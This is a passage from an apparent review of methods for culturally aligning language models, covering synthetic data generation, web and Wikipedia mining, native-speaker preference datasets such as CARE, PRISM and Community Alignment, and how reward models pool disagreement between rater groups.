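The findings apply only partly to data that a model has expanded. CultureLLM's examples contain no disagreement within a culture, so a model trained on them is even less likely to learn any. But separate models for each culture can at least keep different averages, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained one model on all 14 countries. They also tested the models only on the topics used in training and used no open-ended answers, so their results don't show whether stories or advice written by a teacher model would cause the same collapse.

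### Selecting for what sets a culture apart

*CAReDiO* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach, selecting examples that make cultures look different. Its data covers Britain, China, South Korea, India and Singapore. The data contains no survey answers, although its 38 topics draw partly on theories of value that survey researchers use.

GPT-4o-mini first answers general questions as a member of each culture, compares the answers, and rewrites the questions to bring out the contrasts. For example, "How important is family to you?" would get much the same answer everywhere, so it can become a question about the role of elders in family decisions for a collectivist culture, or about independence from relatives for an individualist one. The model then answers for one culture, given its answers for several others, which encourages it to emphasise the differences.

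The selection step groups similar examples and keeps the most central one from each group. Each of these receives a score

$$s=r\,d,\qquad d=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\big(1-\cos(e,e_i)\big)$$

Here $r$ measures how representative the example is. In the simpler version, $r$ is the size of the group. The distinctiveness $d$ is the average distance between the answer's embedding $e$ and the embeddings $e_i$ of answers to the same question for four other cultures.

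This score can favor stereotypes, because an answer scores highest if the teacher often gives it for one culture and rarely for others. Suppose 40 Chinese examples say that a good son takes his father in, at a distance of 0.5 from the other cultures' answers, and 10 discuss how to compare care homes, at a distance of 0.2. The scores are 20 and 2. The care-home answer would probably never reach the training set, although many Chinese families need it. The most prominent terms in the finished data include "filial piety" and "Spring Festival" for China and "afternoon tea" for Britain.

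Even so, the method brought models closer to survey results that the teacher had not received. The researchers tested this on GlobalOpinionQA by comparing each model's probabilities for the answer options with the shares of people who chose them, which avoids the temperature problem. Training on 1,000 examples per culture raised similarity from 78.4 to 81.3 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 81.3 to 84.8 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Telling the models to play someone from the culture, without this training, gave 79.3 and 82.2.

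Better agreement on values did not always bring better knowledge. On CulturalBench-Hard, a set of true-or-false questions about customs in different countries, Llama improved from 29.0 to 34.9, but Qwen fell from 35.8 to 32.4. The largest gains came on questions from PRISM, where GPT-4o, not native speakers, rated the answers' cultural awareness. Qwen's rating rose from 2.3 to 4.0 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for role-play. The training data emphasises what sets each culture apart, and a model judging cultural awareness may give higher ratings for that emphasis.

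### Searching the web

Local documents can correct a teacher model's assumptions only if they contain something the model would not have generated itself. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents CultureManager, a system that gets its documents from web searches.

A developer supplies a list of cultures and some unlabelled examples of the task the model will perform. GPT-4o writes search queries, some about the task and others about the culture in general. A search program collects web pages through Google, and GPT-4o summarises them and turns the summaries into labelled training examples in the format of the task. The researchers generated about 1,000 examples per culture and trained one adapter on each set. When someone uses the system, the underlying model predicts which culture the text belongs to and selects the matching adapter, or none.

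The published examples suggest that the search adds little. A query about "traditional Korean family values" led to a question about the family's role in education, and the answer marked correct was that parents should be actively involved. A query about German values at work led to the answer that Germans follow rules strictly. Both queries already contained a generalisation, and web pages that match it will tend to repeat it. GPT-4o wrote the queries, summaries, questions and labels, and nobody checked the finished examples.

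CultureManager had a higher average score than CultureLLM in each of five languages, across ten tasks such as detecting hate speech, gender bias or spam. The gap ranged from 1 point in Spanish to 18 in Chinese. The Chinese gain came about equally from spam detection and gender bias detection, and the gender bias score varied widely between training runs. In Arabic, a detailed prompt without training scored 56.3, nearly as high as CultureManager's 57.2.

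CultureManager also did better than CultureLLM on CulturalBench questions, which test knowledge more directly. It led by 1 to 13 points for China, Germany, South Korea, Spain and Turkey, and the gains over the untrained model were large in all five countries. But CultureManager generates data in the test's true-or-false format, while CultureLLM uses survey questions in a different format. A fair comparison would put the survey material into the true-or-false format too.

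Adapter selection would also fail in the father's case. It worked more than 95% of the time on most tasks, where the language often indicates the culture. An English question that mentions no country lacks that clue, so the system would probably use no adapter.

### Finding concepts that other languages lack

*C-Mining* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid search queries that steer the results by drawing its topics from a collection of documents. It uses multilingual embeddings, which tend to place the same idea in different languages close together. The Chinese word for "mathematics" lies near the German one, for example, but *jianghu*, a Chinese term for a world of martial heroes with its own moral code, has no close counterpart and stays among other Chinese concepts. C-Mining treats this isolation as a sign of cultural content.

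The researchers took 3 million English Wikipedia articles and 1 million each in Chinese, Japanese, German, French and Spanish.

1. **Remove noise.** A program discards entries about dates, numbers and measurements. It computes an embedding of each remaining article's title and first paragraph, then groups the articles in each language by topic.
2. **Keep typical articles.** Within each group, it measures the average distance from an article to its five nearest neighbours and keeps those below the median.
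3. **Keep connected articles.** It compares every paragraph in an article with every other. If $P_{ij}$ is the share of paragraph $i$'s total similarity that belongs to paragraph $j$, the article's score is $H=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\log P_{ij}$. The program prefers high scores, which are meant to indicate a coherent text.
4. **Compare languages.** It combines the remaining articles from all six languages and groups them again. It keeps a group only if it has at least five articles and more than 80% of them are in one language. The articles in these groups are the "culture points".
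5. **Write the examples.** Qwen3-235B receives the most central articles from a group and writes multiple-choice, true-or-false and short-answer questions with answers.

This produced 50,000 training pairs. Finding the culture points costs about $11 per million articles, compared with roughly $1,750 for having GPT-4o choose them.

The third step probably favours long articles over coherent ones. The highest possible score is $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of paragraphs, so a rambling article with 50 paragraphs can easily outscore a well-organised one with five. This favours subjects that Wikipedia editors have written about at length.

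Zeng and colleagues compared their data with CultureBank (2024), CultureSPA and CultureLLM by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 7B on each dataset. CultureBank collects people's own accounts of cultural practices from social platforms such as TikTok. CultureSPA uses questions on which a model changes its answer when told to consider a culture. Among the benchmarks, BLEnD tests everyday knowledge, CultureScope tests several levels of cultural understanding, and SAGE tests how models apply social norms to complex situations. The first row below gives the model's scores before fine-tuning, and the other rows show how many points each dataset added or removed.

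| Training data | CulturalBench-Hard | CultureScope | SAGE | BLEnD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (score) | 34.8 | 80.6 | 93.2 | 77.1 |
| CultureLLM | +4.2 | −2.9 | −3.2 | −2.4 |
| CultureBank | +5.4 | +1.9 | +3.0 | +0.6 |
| CultureSPA | −4.6 | +1.6 | −0.7 | +1.6 |
| C-Mining | +6.0 | +2.0 | +3.4 | +3.8 |

C-Mining scored highest on all four tests, but only its lead on BLEnD is clear. It beat CultureBank by about eight of 1,228 questions on CulturalBench-Hard, and its lead on the other two tests was less than half a point. CultureLLM lowered three of the four scores, which suggests that training on survey opinions can interfere with factual knowledge about cultures.

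These rankings also depend on who runs the comparison. Yao, Yi and colleagues tested the same model on CulturalBench-Hard after training it on 1,000 examples per culture. They found that CultureLLM raised the score by 7.5 points and CultureBank lowered it by 3.8, whereas Zeng and colleagues found that CultureLLM raised it by 4.2 and CultureBank by 5.4. Differences in the amount of data and the cultures covered may explain the disagreement, but a one-point lead is not a good reason to choose one method over another.

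The best evidence for C-Mining is a comparison that changes only the source material for the questions. With the larger Qwen3-32B, questions based on randomly chosen Wikipedia articles lowered the BLEnD score from 82.6 to 81.1, while questions based on culture points raised it to 85.8. Selecting material within each language alone raised it only to 83.4, so comparing languages seems to find useful material. On SAGE, however, the random articles produced more than two thirds of the full method's gain, so much of the improvement there may come from practice with that kind of question.

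The method has a more basic limitation for advice about the father. People everywhere have ageing parents, so Wikipedia articles on elder care in German, Japanese and Chinese would probably end up in the same group, and the fourth step would then remove them. C-Mining looks for things that only one culture has names for, such as *jianghu*, and misses differences in how cultures handle a common problem. When Zeng and colleagues asked their model about Chinese New Year, it added details such as cleaning the house to sweep away bad luck and watching the televised gala. These details are accurate, but a model could learn to include them without changing the advice it gives.

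### Comparing surveys with documents

Survey respondents all answer the same questions, and they include people who would never write about their family online. A survey can measure how a population divides on whether children have a duty to care for their parents, but not what a German who rejects that duty would do when his father falls, or how a Chinese family pays for help. If a developer gives a teacher model only the survey figures, the model has to make up these details.

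Documents describe situations and reasons, but not in proportion to how often they occur. Wikipedia favours what editors consider notable, TikTok favours what gets attention, and a search engine favours pages that match the query, so five thousand posts about resentful daughters-in-law wouldn't show that most daughters-in-law are resentful. Documents in one language can also mix several societies. C-Mining's Spanish articles do not separate Spain from Mexico, and the researchers added extra English articles partly to cover cultures outside their six languages.

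The methods also improved different things, which a single label such as "cultural alignment" can hide.

| Data | Knowledge of facts and norms | Stated values |
|---|---|---|
| CultureLLM | Mixed: better on CulturalBench-Hard, worse on three other tests | About 1 point closer to survey answers |
| Individual survey answers | Not tested | 1.7 to 11.9 points closer, on topics from training |
| CAReDiO | Better for Llama, worse for Qwen | About 3 to 4 points closer |
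| CultureManager | Better for all five countries | Not tested |
| C-Mining | Better on all four tests | Not tested |

The values column mixes two measures, so its figures can't be used to rank the methods. None of the tests measures whether a model gives better advice. Spam or hate speech detection, the most common test in this research, fits neither column.

The two sources could make up for each other's weaknesses if a developer used surveys to set how often each view appears in the data and local documents to supply people's circumstances and reasons. For German data, about half the examples could involve someone who accepts a duty to care for a parent and a third someone who doesn't, in line with the survey. The details of each person's situation would come from sources such as advice columns, care insurance rules and forum threads. Adilazuarda and colleagues combined surveys with stories,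 but their survey data held one answer per culture. Liu and colleagues based their role-played conversations on social norms and used the profiles of individual survey respondents when testing the models.

A mixture like this would at least preserve the disagreement and base the details on local sources. But the teacher model would still write the advice, and survey percentages and forum threads can't show whether a German family would find it useful.

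## Collecting judgements from people in each region

A German family can judge whether advice about their father is useful to them. But asking such families takes time and money, so developers usually have models write most of the data and give local annotators a limited role.

### Four jobs for annotators

Annotators can write prompts, correct what a model has written, rank several model answers, or audit a sample of finished examples. Each task fixes a different problem in the father's case.

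| Job | What it can repair | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Writing prompts | The situation, because the siblings and the shift work are in the question from the start | The answers, if a teacher model still writes them |
| Correcting responses | Wrong facts, stiff phrasing, steps that nobody there could take | The plan of the answer, since an editor who starts from a checklist will probably end with a better checklist |
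| Ranking responses | Which of the available answers counts as better | Anything that none of the answers contains |
| Auditing a sample | Errors in the sample | Missing topics, and errors in the examples nobody checked |

*Pak3H* (2026), an Urdu alignment benchmark, relies mainly on native annotators correcting existing items. They sort the items into categories, adapt them by hand to local culture and then edit the wording with a dictionary. This takes far more work than approving a translation, but the topics still come from the material the annotators receive.

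In *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences*, Liang, Orel and colleagues (2026) used annotators mostly to check model-generated data. Their dataset, ArabPref, covers 22 Arab countries and 200 topics. The team collected English descriptions of local behavior from travel blogs, embassies' travel advice and CultureBank. Gemini 2.5 Flash turned these into preference pairs that contrast a preferred behavior with a discouraged one. Forty annotators, two or three per country, reviewed the test data and rejected 15.25% of the English candidates. Nearly all of them lived in the country they were judging.

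Country-level review catches differences that a single "Arab" label would hide. The preferred behavior on alcohol ranges from strict prohibition in Saudi Arabia and Libya to fairly liberal norms in Lebanon. Holding hands in public is acceptable in Lebanon and in Tunisian cities but discouraged in the Egyptian and Syrian entries.

However, the annotators did not review the training data. If its 15,530 English pairs contain errors at the same rate, about 2,400 of them include something a local would reject. The data probably also reflects an outsider's view, because embassies and travel bloggers write for foreigners. Auditors who reject false statements about Tunisia still have no way to add true ones that are missing.

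### CARE: native ratings of model answers

In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) gave native speakers a larger role. Their dataset has 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture and 31,700 responses, most of them written by models.

A search of existing collections found few cultural questions. In Aya, a large multilingual dataset written by native speakers, only 457 of 14,210 Arabic examples passed the filter. Questions about social norms and everyday common sense were especially rare, so native speakers who had lived abroad wrote 646 more questions. For ideas, they searched social media for phrases such as "culture shock" and "first time to". This method finds habits that people at home would not think to mention, but only those that seem odd from abroad.

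Nine models answered each question. The annotators ranked the answers by cultural appropriateness and rated them from 1 to 10. For training, the team paired the highest-rated answer to each question with the lowest-rated one and applied DPO or one of two similar methods. All three methods worked about equally well. The team held back 150 questions per culture for testing and used GPT-4o to score how well a model's answers matched human reference answers. GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.93 with native ratings. The table shows scores before and after DPO.

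| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.29 → 7.61 | 4.62 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.98 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.90 | 5.33 → 5.85 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.89 | 3.30 → 3.87 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.39 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

Every score rose, and a quarter of the Chinese pairs, fewer than 400, was enough for some improvement. Training on rankings also worked better than training on demonstrations. Fine-tuning Qwen directly on CARE's question-and-answer data instead lowered its Chinese score from 7.29 to 5.40.

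Guo and colleagues also trained the models on generic preference data, which rewards qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness, and report that CARE did better with 3 to 17 times fewer examples. That ratio fits the translated Arabic and Japanese sets, but the Chinese sets were similar in size to CARE's, with between 1,100 and 2,000 pairs against 1,513. CARE beat the best generic set in 10 of 12 combinations of model and language, but by more than a quarter of a point in only three of them.

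CARE also differs from the generic sets in both its topics and its raters, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. MAPO, a baseline that takes its preference signal from models instead of people, produced about 70% of CARE's average gain when the team applied it to CARE's questions. The choice of questions may therefore account for much of the benefit. A cleaner test would keep CARE's questions and answers but replace the native raters' scores with a model judge's.

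Liang and colleagues tested CARE independently. They trained models separately on its Arabic part, which contains fewer than 1,000 questions, and on the 31,060 pairs in ArabPref, then evaluated them on ArabPref's multiple-choice questions. Qwen's English accuracy rose from 63.3% to 67.5% with CARE and to 67.0% with ArabPref. The Arabic accuracy of Jais, an Arabic-focused model, rose from 39.4% to 45.6% with CARE but only to 40.2% with ArabPref. CARE's small set with native ratings thus roughly matched ArabPref's much larger set, which a model had written for this kind of test. Both models still scored far below GPT-5.4, which reached 79.2% in English and 75.9% in Arabic without this training.

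CARE's use of native annotators works better for some questions than others. Japanese annotators said they knew the answers to 93% of the common-sense questions without looking them up, but only 17% of those about particular cultural entities. Native annotators are therefore good judges of answers about manners, but may be guessing when the question is about a minor historical figure.

More importantly for the example of the father, CARE left out highly sensitive and controversial topics because people disagree about them. Two independent groups of annotators gave very similar ratings (Krippendorff's alpha was at least 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement), but leaving out these topics made agreement more likely. One of CARE's opinion questions is whether Chinese people like stinky tofu, and the model answer is that some do and some don't. Such an answer is harder to write for someone who has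 to decide where his father will live.

### Whether stronger models gain more

Guo and colleagues conclude that models with a better initial grasp of a culture benefit more from native preferences. If so, spending the same amount on annotation for each culture would help well-documented cultures most and widen the gap between them and the rest.

The mechanism is plausible because preference training changes how often a model gives answers it can already produce. Suppose training multiplies the odds of a good local answer by 10. A model that gave this answer 20% of the time will then give it 71% of the time, but one that gave it 0.1% of the time will reach only 1%. Ranking has a similar limit, because if all nine answers are uninformed, the one ranked first will be too.

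The scores only partly support this. Mistral started lowest and gained least, but Llama started almost as low in Chinese, at 3.78 compared with Mistral's 3.53, and gained 1.10 points while Mistral gained 0.08. This suggests that something other than the starting score made the difference between the two models. Llama's average gain across the three cultures was also about twice Gemma's or Qwen's, but the strongest models may have had less room to improve, so these results do not show that Llama will overtake them.

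A better test uses Swallow, a set of models that researchers trained further on Japanese text. This training raised the Japanese scores of Llama, Gemma and Mistral by 1.1 to 3.1 points, and CARE's ratings then added 0.1 to 0.4. For Mistral, the ratings had no effect before the Japanese training and added 0.40 points after it, as the theory predicts. For Llama and Gemma, the ratings helped slightly less after the training than before. Japanese text helped all three models much more than Japanese ratings did, so a developer whose model has little knowledge of a place should probably look for text first.

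### Regional models and what they are made of

*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models built in a region solve this problem by comparing six models for Indian users with six global ones.

On the 94 survey questions where Indian and American opinion differ most, none of the Indian models leaned significantly towards Indian opinion when asked in English, and three leaned towards American opinion. On a map of values based on survey answers, the average American was closer to the average Indian than any Indian model was with the default prompt.

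Four of the Indian models build on global ones and can be compared with them directly. Accuracy on questions about Indian customs fell in three cases and rose by three points in the fourth. When questions about Indian etiquette named only the country, Sarvam-M, the best of the Indian models, answered 35% correctly, against 61% for its base model. In one scenario, a guest passes the salt with only her left hand, which many Indians consider disrespectful. The base model answered that this was unacceptable, and Sarvam-M answered that it was fine.

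Sarvam-M's two-point drop on Indian customs amounts to about one question, since there were only 46. Agarwal and colleagues call the drop significant, which is possible only if repeated runs of the same question count as separate evidence. The fall on etiquette is stronger evidence, since it amounts to seven or eight of 29 scenarios. The comparison with the average American is weaker than it sounds, because Nguyen and Ahmad found that small changes in wording can move a model a long way on the same map.

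The team also asked 115 Indians to write short texts, some with suggestions from Sarvam-M or GPT-4o. For foods and public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. When one participant chose Independence Day as a favourite festival, the model suggested a barbecue. Telling the model that the user was Indian made all the first suggestions Indian, but the descriptions still read like a travel brochure, with phrases such as "spices that tell a story".

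So developing a model locally does not guarantee local training data. Several of the Indian models learned to follow instructions from English examples that their developers had machine-translated into Hindi. These examples carry the same assumptions whether a laboratory in India or California uses them. Agarwal and colleagues mainly blame the lack of Indian material in pretraining. They did not test this directly, but the Swallow results are consistent with it. India also has many people who could have written or ranked examples, but the developers of most of these models seem to have relied on translation instead.

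### PRISM: the choice of raters changes the result

CARE relied on nine main annotators, two each for Chinese and Arab culture and five for Japanese. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), an earlier project, drew on 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants described themselves and their values in a survey, then talked to chatbots about subjects they chose, though some conversations had to concern their values or a controversial subject. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a sliding scale. Researchers can link each of the 8,011 conversations to the person who rated it.

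The best model depended on who was rating. Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than overall, and Mistral 7B seven places higher among those from Africa. Some of this variation is noise, since even random groups of 100 people produced quite different rankings. People also asked about different things, but their preferences still differed when they asked the same question, such as whether God exists.

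Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose a model for everyone. They drew people at random from the American sample, found the model this group rated highest, and measured how well it suited everyone else. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that others disliked. A group of 100 men generally chose worse for the whole sample than a mixed group of the same size. A group of 100 white participants chose well for the whole sample on average, but non-white participants were worse off. No model was the first choice more than 45% of the time, even though each person was comparing only four.

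### Community Alignment: people need real alternatives

Even well-chosen raters can only choose among the answers they are shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) examined this problem at Meta in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They first surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday requests. One was a model's default answer, and the team had selected the other three to differ in values, for example by being more religious or more secular.

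In every country, people's choices differed widely. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, their answers clustered around secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of the human respondents had preferences in that range. When asked in Hindi, some models gave more traditional answers.

In the usual method, a model answers the same prompt several times, with some randomness. Sets of four such answers included at least one that leaned traditional only 15% of the time. A standard model of choice shows why this matters. Let $q$ be the general quality of an answer, $t$ how traditional it is, and $u$ how much a particular person cares about tradition. The probability that this person prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ is

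$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-[(q_A-q_B)+u(t_A-t_B)]}}$$

If both answers are equally secular, $t_A-t_B$ is zero and $u$ disappears from the formula. A devout rater and an atheist will then give the same labels, however many comparisons they make. If four answers about the father all recommend touring care homes, an Indonesian rater can only reward the one that is written best.

To fix this, the team asks one model to write all four answers together and make them represent diverse values, a method they call negatively correlated sampling. This raised the share of sets with a traditional option from 15% to 60%. To test the effect on training, the team used the prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o play a rater who always prefers a given value. Models fine-tuned on ordinary answers barely moved towards that value, even when the answers came from 21 different models. Models fine-tuned on answers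 from the new method beat their original versions in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons.

This is good evidence that uniform answers prevent learning, but weaker evidence about real people, because the simulated rater had one fixed value and also graded the results. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their negative result is the stronger one. The alternatives are also limited to the variety a model produces. If asked for diverse answers about the father, a model might produce answers based on duty, independence and self-care, but none that accounts for the eldest brother expecting to decide. Annotators could fill that gap by writing a fifth answer when none of the four fits.

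The team used this method to collect the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are not in English, and 44% include the annotator's explanation of their choice. The annotators wrote many of the prompts themselves. A Llama model generated the others as 1,146 English prompts, which professional translators translated into the other languages. These prompts therefore keep an English framing that local raters could have replaced.

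### Who counts as representative

The plan was to recruit annotators who matched each country's users of generative AI, a narrower group than its population, but recruitment fell short even with Meta's resources. In India, 69% of the annotators were men, 74% were under 35, and about four in five had finished post-secondary education. Annotators had to read instructions and write explanations in English. Many people over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call.

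After a second round of recruitment, the team selected a subset of 2,215 people with a better balance of age, gender and ethnicity. They could not balance education, and they warn against treating the subset as fully representative. PRISM has similar limits. All of its participants spoke English and came from one online platform, which offered census-matched samples only for Britain and the United States. Kirk and colleagues describe their sample as skewed towards white, Western and educated people.

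PRISM's demographic questions and Community Alignment's demographic tables don't distinguish urban from rural participants. This matters in the father's case, because a villager with no care home within reach might rank the answers differently from an engineer in Bengaluru, and online recruitment in English will find many more engineers than villagers.

A developer has to decide whom the raters should represent. Current users are the easiest to find, but a sample of them leaves out people whom existing models serve badly. A sample of the whole population includes many who may never use the product. For judging advice about ageing parents, neither group is obviously right, and people who have cared for an ageing parent might be better raters.

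### Disagreement and majority votes

Recruiting more varied raters makes disagreement more visible. In Meta's survey, the two dimensions of value explained little of the difference between countries but a good deal of the difference within each one. If the developer then reduces the ratings to one label per country, the disagreement within each country is lost, and the effort of finding varied raters is wasted.

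Suppose 60% of a region's people would prefer the answer about taking the father in, and the developer keeps only the answer that most raters choose. That answer wins 65% of the time with three raters, 75% with 11 and 98% with 101. Hiring more raters identifies the region's majority preference more reliably, but it also removes the minority's preference from the data almost completely.

The alternative is to store each person's choice. Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each, so a researcher can see whether a group split six to four or agreed. Individual labels let developers represent a minority's preferences, but those preferences can still be lost when developers train a reward model on the labels and then use it to train a chatbot. If the penalty for drifting from the base model is weak, the chatbot can end up giving almost only the answer that a slight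 majority of raters preferred, as in the care-home example near the start.

### Pay, cost and how few labels are enough

PRISM paid £9 an hour for a task that took about 70 minutes. For 1,500 people, this comes to roughly £15,750 in wages, or 58p for each of the 27,172 messages whose answers they rated. CARE paid its Chinese and Arabic annotators $18 an hour. Community Alignment paid between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education. If each comparison took three minutes, wages would have totalled roughly $330,000 to $1 million. Training on CultureLLM's model-written data cost about $6 per culture.

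Kirk and colleagues note that the people who provide feedback do not usually share in the profits from it. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that local universities and civil-society groups look after small collections of prompts and norms, and decide who may use them. Unlike an hourly wage, this would also give a community some say over mistakes in how others describe it.

One way to reduce the cost is to collect a few hundred judgements and use a model to extend them. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) does this in four steps.

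1. People from the target group label up to 500 preference pairs.
2. A language model reads each response, and a program records its activations, the numbers that the model computes internally, from layers just past the middle.
3. A linear probe, which is a very small classifier, learns to tell preferred responses from rejected ones using those numbers.
4. The probe labels 50,000 new pairs, and the developer trains on them with DPO or a similar method.

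With 500 labels each, this method beat training directly on the labelled pairs, and in most settings it was competitive with training on 50 to 100 times as many human labels. Small models did no better than chance when asked directly which response was better, but a probe could still find a usable signal inside them.

The researchers also found that, in one base model, PRISM's preferred and rejected answers produced clearly different average activations. This difference shrank or vanished after the model's standard post-training, which they take as a sign that aligned models are poor judges for people outside the mainstream. That may be right, but Kirk and colleagues found that formatting and refusals explained some of the differences in PRISM's scores, so the original difference in activations may not have been cultural.

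The main training experiments used general datasets about helpfulness and harmlessness, so they don't show that 500 Indonesian labels would be enough for advice about families. The probe's accuracy ranged from 58% to 75% for the smallest model. At 62%, about 19,000 of the 50,000 new labels would be wrong. A linear probe also learns a single direction of preference, so if the 500 labels come from a divided community, it will learn something like the average view and apply it to all 50,000 new labels.

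At PRISM's rates, labelling 500 comparisons would cost about £290 in wages, whether two students did it or 250 people in different towns. The 250 people would be harder to find, but the developer could at least see where they disagree before a probe or a reward model averages their labels.

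## Reward models and model judges that take account of culture

Developers usually train a reward model on the labels they collect. A chatbot trained on that model's scores can learn only the differences between people that the reward model captures, and ordinary reward models capture very few.

### How pooling settles a disagreement

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

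$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 predicts an even split, and a gap of 1 predicts that raters will choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. Training sets the scores so that these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible, but the formula doesn't account for who made each choice.

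Suppose two groups of raters compare two answers to the question about the father. One answer tells the user to refuse her eldest brother directly, and the other suggests raising the matter through an aunt. Group A prefers the direct answer 80% of the time and group B 30% of the time. If A supplies 70% of the comparisons, the pooled rate is

$$0.7\times 0.8+0.3\times 0.3=0.65$$

The reward model fits this by scoring the direct answer 0.62 higher, and it does so for every user. It would have scored the direct answer 0.85 lower if it had been fitted to B's comparisons alone.

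Training the chatbot then amplifies the majority's preference. If the base model gives both answers equally often and $\beta$ is 5 in the formula near the start, the trained chatbot gives the direct answer 96% of the time. Users in group B nearly always get the answer that their group rejected in 70% of comparisons.

Recruiting more raters from B would not solve this. If B supplied half of the comparisons, the pooled rate would be 55%, so raters would still prefer the direct answer overall. B would have to supply more than 60% to reverse the result, and then A's users would get the answer they like less. Giving each group the answer it prefers would match the raters' choices 77% of the time, compared with 65% for always giving the direct answer.

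### Four designs and what they cost

| Design | Data it needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A separate reward model for each culture | A full set of comparisons from every culture | Cultures with little data get weak models, and each model still pools the people within its culture |
| One reward model told the culture or the user's values | Comparisons that record the rater's culture or values | The model may ignore the label or respond to it with a stereotype |
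| Several reward models combined | The same as separate models, plus a rule for weighting them | An average brings pooling back |
| A model judge that works from local criteria | Few or no comparisons if a prompt is enough, but tens of thousands if the judge needs training | The criteria may be generic or stereotyped |

Native speakers rated the roughly 1,500 pairs in CARE's Chinese training set. At that size, separate reward models for ten cultures would need 15,000 pairs. A single model that receives the culture as an input could need fewer than 1,500 pairs to add another culture. It would already have learned from the others that, for example, a wrong pension rule makes an answer worse, and would only have to learn where the new culture differs.

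Combining models well is difficult. In the example, A's own model would score the direct answer 1.39 higher than the alternative, and B's would score it 0.85 lower. Averaging these differences, weighted by each group's share of the data, puts the direct answer 0.72 ahead, which is slightly worse for B than pooling was.

To protect the group that likes an answer least, a developer could instead choose the answer whose lowest score from any group is highest. But Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, and the choice can depend on where the zero is set. If the indirect answer scores 0 in both models, the direct answer scores 1.39 and −0.85, so the rule picks the indirect one. If the direct answer scores 0 in both, the indirect answer scores −1.39 and 0.85, so the rule picks the direct one. The developer would need to put the two models' scores on a common scale, which can't be done from comparisons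 alone.

### Values that come with the base model

Even a separate reward model for Indonesia would normally start from an existing language model, because a few thousand comparisons cannot teach a model Indonesian. The reward model then inherits preferences from that starting model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. It compared the scores each model gave to different one-word answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

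Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Llama gave higher rankings to words about individual goals, such as "success", while those built on Gemma gave higher rankings to words about relationships. In one pair, trained by the same developer on the same preference data, the Gemma version gave its top scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom". The underlying models differed in the same way before any preference training, and the difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data.

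This closely resembles the conflict between independence and family duty in the care-home question. A small set of Indonesian comparisons might not remove this lean. The lean could also mislead anyone comparing cultures, because if a Dutch reward model starts from Llama and an Indonesian one from Gemma, part of the difference between them comes from Meta's and Google's base models. The measured differences were moderate, though (effect size 0.40 to 0.43), and one-word answers are very different from a paragraph of advice.

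### Telling a reward model about the user

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested whether a description of a group is enough to change the preferences of seven open reward models, using data gathered mostly in 2024. Elle converted each model's scores for the answer options in American opinion surveys into a distribution and compared it with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

Elle described the target group in the prompt with a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a survey question with its answer. The effects were small (0.06 to 0.15), and most models matched the group better without the description. In a separate test on stereotypes, the descriptions made two of five models more likely to prefer the stereotyped sentence and one less likely.

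These reward models were probably never trained on such descriptions paired with different preferences, so they had little chance to learn to use them. Training them on labelled comparisons could work better than adding a label afterwards.

*Reward Model Perspectives* also gives a reason not to expect much from combining existing reward models. The models varied a lot in how closely they matched people overall, but they largely matched the same groups best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Averaging them would therefore preserve the bias toward those groups.

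In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave reward models and model judges much more information about the user. They built 288 user profiles from World Values Survey answers and four preferences about style, such as whether the user likes long or short answers. GPT-4o wrote pairs of responses that took opposite positions on a value, and rewrote them in different styles. Six models then had to pick the response that suited the user.

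The best model chose correctly 42% of the time without a profile, about 75% with a full profile of around 200 statements about values, and over 99% with only the relevant facts. That last figure is high partly because Ghate and colleagues kept only the pairs that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly under those conditions. The drop to 75% is still informative, since the full profile included the same relevant facts. For the question about the father, a developer would do better to find the user's views on family duty and send the reward model only those, rather than everything known about the user.

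The models also tended to favor style over values. When one response matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, the models chose the one with the preferred style about 33 percentage points more often. The gap remained when the user's profile had equal numbers of statements about values and style. For example, a user who believes in caring for parents at home and likes short answers could easily get a short answer about care homes instead of home care.

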